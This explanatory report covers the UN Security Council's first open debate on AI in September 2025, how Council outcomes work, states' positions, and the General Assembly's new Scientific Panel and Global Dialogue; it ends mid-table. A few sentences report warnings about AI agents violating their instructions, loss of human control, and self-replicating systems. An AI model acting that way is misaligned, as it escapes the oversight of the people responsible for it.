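# What the Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI produced, and how it relates to the UN's new AI bodies

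## How the Security Council deals with a subject such as AI

On 24 September 2025 the United Nations Security Council held its first open debate on artificial intelligence. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the debate, which ended without a formal text in the Council's name. A day later the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. The General Assembly had set it up in August, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The debate and the Dialogue are separate processes under different UN organs, which have different members and powers.

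The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. All 193 member states have one vote each in the Assembly. The Assembly can discuss almost anything, but its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. The Council must send the Assembly an annual report, which the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Draft 2025 Report to General Assembly* describes as part of a conversation between the two.

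Nothing in the UN Charter prevents the Council from taking up AI. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, argues that the Charter's rules concern effects rather than the means that cause them. The Council decides for itself what threatens the peace, and it has interpreted the phrase broadly enough to include the Ebola outbreak in Africa in 2014. The limits on Council action are political. Most of the UN's detailed work on rules for technology happens in the General Assembly, which took up the security of computer networks in 1998 on a Russian proposal and has since drawn up eleven voluntary norms for states. Some Council members, especially Russia, do not want the Council to get ahead of such work.

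The Council also has no standing agenda item on technology and receives no regular report on it. It meets on the subject when a member wants it to, usually the member holding the Council presidency, which rotates monthly and allows that member to pick a special theme. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between late 2016 and the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

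### What a meeting can leave behind

A product is a text issued in the name of the whole Council, and it can be a resolution, a presidential statement or a press statement. Texts for which the Council as a body takes no responsibility rank below these. The United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council* sets out the voting rules for products.

| Text | Who must agree | Standing |
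|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto by a permanent member | Council decision; can bind every UN member |
| Presidential statement | All 15 members | Council document, read out at a public meeting; rarely makes binding demands |
| Press statement | All 15 members | Press release on behalf of the members; not a Council document |
| Joint statement by some members | Those who put their names to it | Position of those states |
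| Chair's summary | The state in the chair | That state's own account |
| Meeting record | Nobody | Verbatim text of the speeches |

A resolution carries the most weight of the Council's products, but it needs less agreement than a presidential statement or a press statement. Members vote on resolutions, and an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. In February 2025, for example, the Council passed a resolution on Ukraine although France and Britain abstained. Both kinds of statement need the consent of all 15 members, so a single elected member can block them. They have also become less common. The Council agreed on eight presidential statements in 2025, against an average of 22 a year from 2011 to 2020, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council in 2025 and the Year Ahead* (2026). It issued 34 press statements, against an average of almost 88 a year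 from 2013 to 2022. It also adopted 44 resolutions, the fewest since 1991. With the Council producing so few texts, it was not unusual for a debate that year to end without one.

The legal force of presidential statements is disputed. CFR Education's *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017*, a teaching text from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the common view that they are not binding. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a handbook on the Council's procedure, disagree. In *Understanding Notes by the President as "decisions" of the Security Council* (2019), they point out that the Charter never uses the word "resolution", only "decisions", and that the Council may publish a decision in any format. In their view, a statement's force depends on its content. Their examples in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (2016) include a demand that the armed group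 Boko Haram cease hostilities and release its captives. They grant that members put most mandatory provisions into resolutions, because people think resolutions carry more weight. The dispute has little practical effect for a general subject like AI, since a statement that makes no demand contains nothing to enforce.

Press statements rank lower still. The UN issues them with the disclaimer "not an official record", and members often settle for one when they cannot agree on anything more formal, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Press Statement* (2012). They can still matter. On 8 March 2000 some members blocked a presidential statement on women and peace and security, so the president read the text to the press instead. Later that year the Council cited that statement in resolution 1325, the founding text of its work on the subject.

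A group of states that cannot get a Council product, or does not seek one, can issue its own statement. On 20 June 2024, the day South Korea chaired a Council debate on cybersecurity, its foreign minister read out the Republic of Korea's *Joint Statement on the use of Information and Communications Technology* (2024) on behalf of 63 countries, most of them outside the Council. The state holding the presidency can also write its own summary of a meeting or of the whole month, as Malta did for its April presidency in the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024). The meeting record is published whether or not states agree on anything. It is evidence of what each government said, not of any Council decision.

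### Open debates, briefings and Arria-formula meetings

The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a guide to its own working methods, describes its meeting formats. At a briefing, officials or outside experts speak first and Council members may respond. In a debate, other states may also take part if the matter directly concerns them or they have a special interest in it. In an open debate, any UN member may ask to speak, but only the Council's 15 members can agree on an outcome.

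One or more members, called "penholders", draft a text outside the chamber and negotiate it with the rest. They usually then place it under a silence procedure, in which the text stands unless a member objects ("breaks silence") before a deadline. Any member may also ask for more time. The Council can adopt the text at the meeting itself or, after some open debates, at a later date, so that it can include points from the speeches. The Council discusses AI under a general agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", and can adopt texts under that item. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 2025* (2025) lists a resolution for one other meeting under the item, on 22 July, and a presidential statement for another, on 24 October.

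Arria-formula meetings are less formal. They began in March 1992, when a Croatian priest wanted to tell the Council about the violence he had seen in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, could find no formal way for the Council to hear him, so he invited his colleagues to the delegates' lounge. Members can hold such a meeting without everyone's consent, and it usually leaves no record or outcome, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020). The Council has agreed to a background note under which these meetings "do not constitute an activity of the Council", according to the website of Sievers and Daws's handbook, *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. They are useful as groundwork for Council action. Poland held one on people with disabilities in armed conflict in December 2018, and the Council adopted a resolution on the subject six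 months later.

### How AI reached the Council

Britain was the first country to bring AI before the Council, holding a briefing on the technology's opportunities and risks on 18 July 2023, during its presidency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told members that AI could help to identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires, but that it could also reinforce discrimination and give authoritarian governments new means of surveillance. That December, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI's role in hate speech and false information.

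The second formal meeting took place on 19 December 2024, under the American presidency. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), lists Secretary of State Antony Blinken as chair and two computer scientists as briefers alongside Guterres. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for free and open-source models and saw no evidence that AI at the time posed an existential risk. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University called for more public investment and proposed an international research institute. Guterres asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also urged governments to move quickly on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which existed yet. Governments had promised both three months earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among all UN member states, and were to set them up under the General Assembly, outside the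 Council.

Greece, France and South Korea followed with an Arria-formula meeting on 4 April 2025. Most participants wanted the Council to keep discussing AI, and several suggested using AI tools for early warning in peacekeeping missions. One member, which Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not name, suggested that the Council could review new technologies at intervals, as some of its committees have been tasked with doing. Another member stressed state sovereignty and opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. None of the four meetings, formal or informal, led to a Council product.

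### The 2024 statement on scientific developments

The Council has agreed on only one product about technology as a subject in its own right, and it does not mention AI. This is the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), S/PRST/2024/6, which Switzerland drafted for its presidency in October 2024. On the eve of the meeting, the draft was still under a silence procedure due to end on the morning of Monday, 21 October (Security Council Report, 2024). That day, four experts briefed the Council on quantum technology, artificial general intelligence (AI that would match human abilities in every area) and other fields, and members then adopted the text unanimously (United Nations, 2024). The adoption took place in a separate meeting, and the recording, the United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security*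 (2024), lasts two minutes and fifteen seconds.

Most of the statement consists of principles. The Council affirms that scientific developments must be consistent with international law and takes note of the Assembly's work on new technologies. It recognises that several fields of science are converging, that this may speed up progress sharply within the decade, and that the results could help or harm international peace and the Council's own work. The statement also covers sharing knowledge with poorer countries, voluntary transfer of technology, and women in science.

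The only commitment is in the last paragraph, where the Council expresses its "continued commitment" to take scientific advances into account more systematically, "where appropriate, and in line with its mandate", so far as they affect peace and security. The word "continued" implies that it was already doing this. This commits the Council to little, since it set no date for another meeting, asked nobody for a report and gave no official or committee a task.

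According to Security Council Report's reconstruction of the talks, earlier drafts tied the commitment to peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention, until one member had those words removed. An attempt to have the Secretary-General provide analysis on these questions also failed. Even so, all five permanent members, including Russia, accepted in a formal document that scientific change deserves the Council's attention. To go further in the September 2025 debate, the Council would have needed only to agree on a text that named AI or asked someone to act on it.

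After the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity, in June 2021, Estonia sounded out members on a draft presidential statement. It dropped the idea after meeting objections over how international law applies to what states do online and concerns about interfering with the General Assembly's talks. South Korea did not seek a statement from the cybersecurity debate it held three years later, and Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024) said beforehand, "No outcome is expected".

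### South Korea's concept note

South Korea took the presidency again in September 2025 and made a meeting on AI its signature event. At the end of August it was still planning a briefing, but it had changed the plan to an open debate by the time its ambassador, Jihoon Cha, circulated the concept note. A presidency uses a concept note to explain a meeting and suggest what speakers might address. The UN issued this one, document S/2025/593, two days before the debate as an annex to Cha's *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025).

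South Korea described AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses, which could support peacekeeping and conflict prevention or be used for disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of weapons of mass destruction. It argued that the Council has a distinct role wherever AI relates to the Council's responsibilities, and that it could draw attention to risks that might "fall outside the scope of other United Nations processes or mandates". This last point partly answers the objection that the Council is intruding on the General Assembly's work.

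The aims were those of a discussion. South Korea wanted high-level reflection on how to get the most out of AI at the least risk, an exchange on how states develop and use it responsibly, including in their armed forces, and some thought about what the Council's role might be. It put four guiding questions to speakers:

- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end?
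- How can the Council help to ensure that AI is applied responsibly and lawfully, for instance in peace processes, early warning and recovery after conflict?
- Which risks of misuse are most urgent, and what can the Council do about them with its existing tools and mandates?
- How can the Council reinforce what the UN and others are already doing?

The last question could have covered the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The note mentions neither, although the Assembly had settled their terms less than a month earlier and the Global Dialogue was to be launched the day after the debate. The Assembly resolution that South Korea cited, 79/239, deals with military AI, and South Korea had put it forward with the Netherlands.

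South Korea also didn't announce that the debate would produce a text. Its note lists the briefers (Guterres and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi) and sets a limit of three minutes per speech, but it includes no draft and no plan to negotiate one. It expresses only the hope that the debate would support the Council's efforts toward "a shared understanding" of AI. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview published the day before, doesn't mention a text under negotiation either. A text could still have followed, because a member can start work on one after a debate, as Estonia did in 2021.

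## What the September 2025 debate produced

The Security Council adopted no product on AI at the September 2025 debate or in the months after it. The best evidence is Security Council Report's March 2026 review of the Council's work on technology. The organization counted one product on technology as a subject in its own right, the Swiss-drafted presidential statement of October 2024, and mentioned a product on AI only as something members might attempt in the future.

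UN sources are consistent with this count. In 2025, the Council adopted one resolution and one presidential statement under the same agenda item, both at other meetings. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press account of the first sitting, covers the speeches and mentions no adopted text. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, the chair adjourned the last sitting when no names remained on the list of speakers.

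Security Council Report mentions no press statement from this debate, though one would be easier to miss because it is not a Council document. It also mentions no summary by South Korea as chair. South Korea could have written one without asking anyone, so its absence is harder to confirm, but a summary would not count as a Council product.

### Three sittings and three briefers

The debate was the Council's 10,005th meeting and took three sittings. President Lee opened it on the afternoon of 24 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders in New York, and at least eight other presidents and prime ministers spoke that day. The Council resumed the debate on 25 September for just over three hours, according to the recording in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). It heard ten more states and Interpol, the international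 police organisation, in a final 50-minute sitting.

UN sources give different dates for that final sitting. The recording's file label gives 25 September, but the transcript's metadata gives 26 September. The later date is probably right, because Türkiye's deputy foreign minister, who spoke first, said he understood that the debate was in its third day.

The debate's main written result is the verbatim record, which the UN publishes in parts as S/PV.10005. It begins with the three briefers' statements. Guterres repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and wanted a treaty by 2026. He also said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly outside the Council, in an expert group that dates from 2016, as Security Council Report noted before the debate. The group works under the Convention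 on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

Bengio told the Council by video that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still do not know how to design systems that will always follow instructions and do no harm. He warned of dangers including loss of human control, help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and an extreme concentration of economic, political or military power. He asked governments for far more research on safe AI and for substantial oversight of the technology.

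Choi was more concerned with who gets to build AI. She said a handful of companies in a few countries make the most advanced models, which perform worse in many languages other than English. She wanted researchers to develop smaller systems that learn from much less data, so that more of the world could take part. In the UN's press account, neither scientist asked the Council for a decision.

### What states wanted the Council to do

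Many governments made requests, which varied widely in ambition. The President of Slovenia (2025), Nataša Pirc Musar, said that the effects of AI on peace and security required "action by the Security Council", but she proposed only regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that bear on international peace and security. Somalia wanted regular monitoring of new AI threats. Even these proposals might have met resistance, since Council members had refused to give the Secretary-General a similar task when they negotiated the 2024 statement.

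Guyana was more interested in what AI could do for the Council. It suggested using AI tools to spot early signs of conflict, monitor false information, assess risks to peacekeeping missions, better enforce sanctions and track ceasefire violations. Denmark made similar suggestions about sanctions and ceasefires. Portugal wanted missions to be equipped to confront disinformation campaigns, and Burundi wanted the Council to include AI in peace operations' mandates. None of this requires a general text on AI, because the Council could write such tasks into a mission's mandate when renewing it.

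Other speakers wanted the Council to make rules. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on the use of AI against humans. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged it to "govern the age of AI" as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Guatemala's foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development. His examples, according to the United Nations' transcript of the first resumption, *Open debate of the Security Council*, were systems that repeatedly improve themselves, copy themselves without human involvement, or help create weapons of mass destruction.

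Morocco suggested an approach like that of resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. In that resolution, adopted in 2004, the Council ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups and to pass laws for the purpose. This is the most far-reaching model anyone offered, because the Council would be legislating for every country. Some states object to this in principle. At the cybersecurity debate in June 2024, Egypt warned against using the Council "as a legislative body", arguing that rules for all states need a process in which all states take part.

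Singapore took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted the Council to use AI in its own work and to give governments a place to compare experience. He added that an AI incident could lead one state to misread another and start a conflict, and that he could not rule out a role for the Council in coordinating the response. Canada thought the Council was well placed to affirm that international law applies to AI. Brazil said the General Assembly remained the right forum for international AI policy. Brazil had also warned against treating AI too much as a security matter at the Council's first AI meeting, in 2023.

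The governments that wanted the Council to do more did not agree on what it should do. A draft asking for briefings would have needed quite different language from one setting red lines, and opponents of the stronger proposals might still have accepted briefings.

### Obstacles to an agreed text

Nothing in Security Council Report's coverage shows that South Korea sought a text. Cha's concept note contains no draft, and Security Council Report foresaw none when it described South Korea's plans in August. The organisation does learn about such efforts, as it later described in some detail how Estonia had privately sounded out members in 2021. The simplest explanation for the lack of a text is that nobody proposed one. South Korea may have held back because it expected to fail, but that is an inference from the other members' positions.

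Those positions would have made it hard to agree on a text. The American representative said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that too much regulation stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve tyranny and conquest. He also called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress, shortly after Bengio had warned the same meeting about loss of control. The United States had itself brought AI to the Council nine months earlier, under the previous administration.

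Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate, and Russia wanted it discussed in broader and more inclusive bodies. Much of his speech, in the United Nations' account, was about the economy. He cited an estimate that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and another, from the International Monetary Fund, that it could take over nearly 40% of jobs. He said rich countries would gain more than poor ones, which could lead to social tension and new conflicts.

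The two objections are hard to meet in one text. Sponsors usually reassure members who worry about duplication by acknowledging the General Assembly's work, as Switzerland did in 2024. But praising the Assembly's work on global AI governance would probably have made a draft less acceptable to the United States. Either country could have vetoed a resolution or withheld its consent from a statement.

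China's position was closer to that of many developing countries. Its executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, called for a consensus on global AI governance and for development that includes everyone. China also wanted ethical norms and ways to hold people accountable, and it asked the Council to treat the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals as a priority.

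Britain and France were more favourable to a Council role. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, the British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, reminded members that his country had first brought AI to the Council two years before. He said that "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, "is on the horizon", and called for resilience. France wanted AI to serve peace and the common good, and stressed that the Council's work should complement other work at the UN.

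African members spoke mostly about unequal access and power. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its data storage and processing capacity, and said that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, directly contradicted the American position by asking for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with so much power.

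Current wars added to the disagreements. Malaysia accused Israel of using Gaza as a testing ground for AI-assisted weapons and called for immediate action against it. Israel replied that some delegations had politicised the debate, and it urged caution about any limits on military AI. Ukraine's foreign minister said that both armies in his country's war with Russia use AI. Pakistan's defence minister said that in its recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. A Council text that discussed how armies already use AI would have had to deal with at least some of these disputes.

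No speaker is known to have put forward a draft even on terrorism, which might have offered a narrower subject. China, Morocco, Yemen and Israel all raised the danger of armed groups using AI, and the Council has dealt with technology longest in its counter-terrorism work.

### The comparison with Estonia's draft

Estonia's attempt to get a presidential statement on cybersecurity in 2021 suggests how members might have received a Korean draft. Estonia's draft expressed concern about the malicious use of computer networks and stressed conflict prevention and cooperation between states. It noted that states' existing legal obligations apply to what they do online, and recognised the General Assembly's progress. Members generally supported these aims, according to Security Council Report, but Estonia gave up because of the objections over international law and the Assembly's talks.

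The trouble over international law arose even though all five permanent members had already accepted in UN talks that the Charter applies to states' conduct online. They disagreed about how particular rules apply, such as when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. A seemingly uncontroversial sentence can therefore fail in the Council if members suspect it will help one side of such an argument.

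A Council draft on AI would have been easier than Estonia's in that it had less to pre-empt, because the UN has no long-standing intergovernmental process on AI's effects on peace and security. But it would have been harder to draw up from existing language. Estonia could borrow wording that governments had worked out in the General Assembly's expert groups since 2004, while South Korea would have had much less to use, chiefly the 2024 Assembly resolution on military AI.

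Negotiations outside the Council had also been difficult. Before adopting the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging agreement, in September 2024, UN members removed a planned section on the risks of misusing digital technologies, including AI, but kept a commitment to continue assessing the risks of military AI. Security Council Report concludes from the Swiss statement of October 2024 that Council members can agree in general terms that technology matters to peace and security, but hesitate over anything that would change the Council's daily work. On that view, South Korea might have obtained a vague text on AI if it had tried, although the American position had hardened since 2024.

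### The joint statement by four members

The closest thing to a product of the debate was a statement that four Council members issued on their own three months later. Denmark, Greece, France and Slovenia released the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025), which Slovenia initiated, on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term. All four countries belong to the European Union, and France was the only permanent member to sign. South Korea, whose term ended the same day, did not sign.

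The four recall the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and pledge to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". "Remain seized" is UN language for keeping a matter under consideration, and many Council resolutions end with the phrase. They write that the misuse of AI may worsen existing conflicts and create additional threats, and describe AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats. They also insist that states follow international law when they use AI, including human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

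Finally, they urge Council members and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". An earlier draft of the 2024 presidential statement also referred to the need to anticipate the effects of scientific developments, but members dropped the reference before they adopted the text. The four could use the word "anticipate" because they didn't need anyone else's consent.

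Four members cannot speak for the Council, so their statement is not a decision that other states must carry out. At most, the four made a political promise about their own conduct, and one of them left the Council the day after the statement.

The statement takes no direct position on how the world should govern AI. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, attributes this careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. She thinks the ambiguity is useful because it lets interested members follow the security effects of AI without a dispute over jurisdiction, but she is unsure whether such a measured approach can keep up with the technology.

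Her reading is fair, though perhaps generous. Members could already raise AI whenever they held the presidency, as South Korea had just done, and the statement gave them no new way to do it. Neither Pytlak nor Security Council Report mentions any request in the statement for the regular briefings that Slovenia's president had proposed in September. The statement's effect would depend on what members did next, and Latvia, which joined the Council in January 2026, had promised during the debate to continue South Korea's work on AI.

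## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and their links to the Council

Governments agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue before the September 2025 debate. IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, traces both to an advisory body on AI that Guterres set up in 2023. The advisers proposed both, and governments promised them in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica then led almost a year of talks on the details. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025, four weeks before the Council's debate.

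The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States let it pass. The same morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegation demanded a recorded vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was alone in opposing it. On AI, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. The group wanted help for poorer countries to build their own skills and infrastructure. The European Union had cared most about the Panel's scientific independence and about including people outside government in the Dialogue.

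### What the Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the official text of resolution 79/325, sets out the full terms. The Panel's main task is to write an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which laws to pass. They can also write shorter briefs on single themes when they see a need.

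The Assembly also set the rules for choosing the Panel's 40 members. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and draws up a list of 40 names, taking account of expertise, region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Assembly then appoints the members to serve in a personal capacity for three years. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

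The first call for applications to the Panel ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. When Guterres's list came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote.

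According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to its core missions, naming international peace and security first. In the Security Council, the United States had also rejected international control of AI, although her argument about core missions, taken alone, would favour discussing AI there. Ukraine supported the Panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in the expert Russia nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

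The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve until 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who had briefed the Council in September, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Seven of the members are nationals of the Council's five permanent members, including two Americans, though none of them represents a government.

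The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Panel presents its report there. For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so its status is similar to that of the summary a Council presidency can write on its own authority.

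The co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a closed discussion said the Panel has a mandate for three years but the Dialogue for only one more meeting. The resolution is less clear-cut, since it provides for a Dialogue every year but fixes the place only for 2026 and 2027.

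### The limit to non-military AI

The Assembly limited the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain" in the opening paragraph of its resolution, so neither covers military AI.

Negotiators tightened this wording over the summer of 2025. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June draft, mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The third revision (UN General Assembly, 2025), published later that month, applied the limit to the resolution itself, but someone could still have argued that the Panel, once it existed, could choose its own subjects. The fourth revision (UN General Assembly, 2025), from July, also applied the limit to the activities of both bodies, and the Assembly adopted that version almost word for word.

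The Panel has treated the limit as firm, even though it appears in the preamble, which usually carries less weight than the numbered paragraphs that follow. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the Panel does not address military uses of AI or lethal autonomous weapons, and that the malicious use of chemical and biological technology in the military domain is outside its mandate.

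This excludes much of what speakers raised in the Council: AI that helps armies choose targets, weapons that operate without human control, and the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. The security risks of civilian AI remain in scope, such as cyberattacks by criminals, disinformation, help for terrorists who want biological weapons, and loss of human control over advanced systems.

The boundary between military and non-military uses is hard to draw in practice because the same model can serve both. An AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to a bank's security staff, a criminal gang and a military cyber unit. The Panel can study its use by the bank and the gang, but apparently not by the military unit.

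### The Assembly's separate work on military AI

The Assembly deals with military AI under resolution 79/239, which it adopted on 24 December 2024. That resolution is much more closely related to the Council debate than resolution 79/325 is. The full title of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) ends with "for international peace and security", and South Korea, one of the two countries that put it forward, also hosted the debate. In it, the Assembly also notes the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, whereas resolution 79/325 does not mention the Council.

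In resolution 79/239, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to decommissioning. It encouraged states to discuss responsible use and to voluntarily help poorer countries. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and list existing and proposed norms, focusing on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own expert group. That report went to the Assembly, and the resolution does not assign the Council any task or entitle it to receive anything.

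The work has continued at a modest pace. In the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write that the Secretary-General published his first report on military AI in 2025 and that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. They judge that many international conversations about AI and security are still exploratory, with governments doing more to define terms and identify concerns than to develop solutions.

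The Assembly has split AI between two processes, since resolution 79/325 leaves out military AI and resolution 79/239 leaves out civilian AI. South Korea, in its concept note for the Council, called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology". The Council, however, can discuss a civilian model and its military use at the same meeting. This is probably the best argument for South Korea's claim that the Council could pick up risks that fall between other UN mandates.

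### The launch on 25 September 2025

The Global Dialogue opened with a three-hour meeting at UN headquarters on the afternoon after the Council debate began. The Assembly had classed it as an "informal meeting", and the programme in the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025) included speeches but no negotiated text. A young campaigner from Youth for Privacy was scheduled to give the closing summary. The Council resumed its debate that afternoon, so the two meetings probably overlapped.

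Guterres called the launch "multilateralism at its best" and said that every country would now have "a seat at the table of AI", according to *UNGA80 / AI Governance Global Dialogue* (2025), a report by UNifeed, the UN's video news service. He promised that the Dialogue would complement the work of groups such as the G7, and he opened the call for Panel candidates. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, chaired the meeting and said that member states had agreed that AI's power was "too important to be left to just a privileged few" (Baerbock, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). She worried about the concentration of research and data centres in few hands, rules that lag behind the technology, and AI's use of energy, but did not mention military uses of AI.

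The day before the launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI in a speech to the Security Council. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), an account of both days for an arms control magazine, quotes that speech and reports no American speech at the launch. Kratsios objected to any international body governing AI, so he did not need to distinguish between the two organs.

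### The Panel's first report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The experts describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late if they wait for it.

Several of the Panel's findings concern security. The Panel cites a test called CyberGym, in which an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best systems' success rate rose from 22.6% in 2025 to 83.1% in 2026. On loss of control, the Panel writes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but the Panel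 considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

Bengio had raised all three dangers with the Council in September 2025, speaking for himself. In the United Nations report, they have the backing of 40 Panel members from every region, including Russia and China. The members affirm broad agreement with the findings but do not have to endorse every point. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence.

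The Panel has announced briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different instruments of AI governance work. It has also suggested briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. Peace and security is not among these subjects, though the Panel is free to add others.

The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The United States had voted against the Panel in February, but it took part at a working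 level in the meeting where the Panel presented its work, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups prioritised safety. Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening session, although the subject is outside the Dialogue's remit.

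The Global Dialogue's written result was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists: AI's promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; narrowing the gaps between countries; protecting human rights, especially those of children; and cooperation among governments and others. None of the four areas is about war or international security, and the co-chairs made no requests of the Security Council.

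### Possible links to the Council

The Council and the two bodies have little in common on paper.

| | Subject | Members | Usual result | Reports to |
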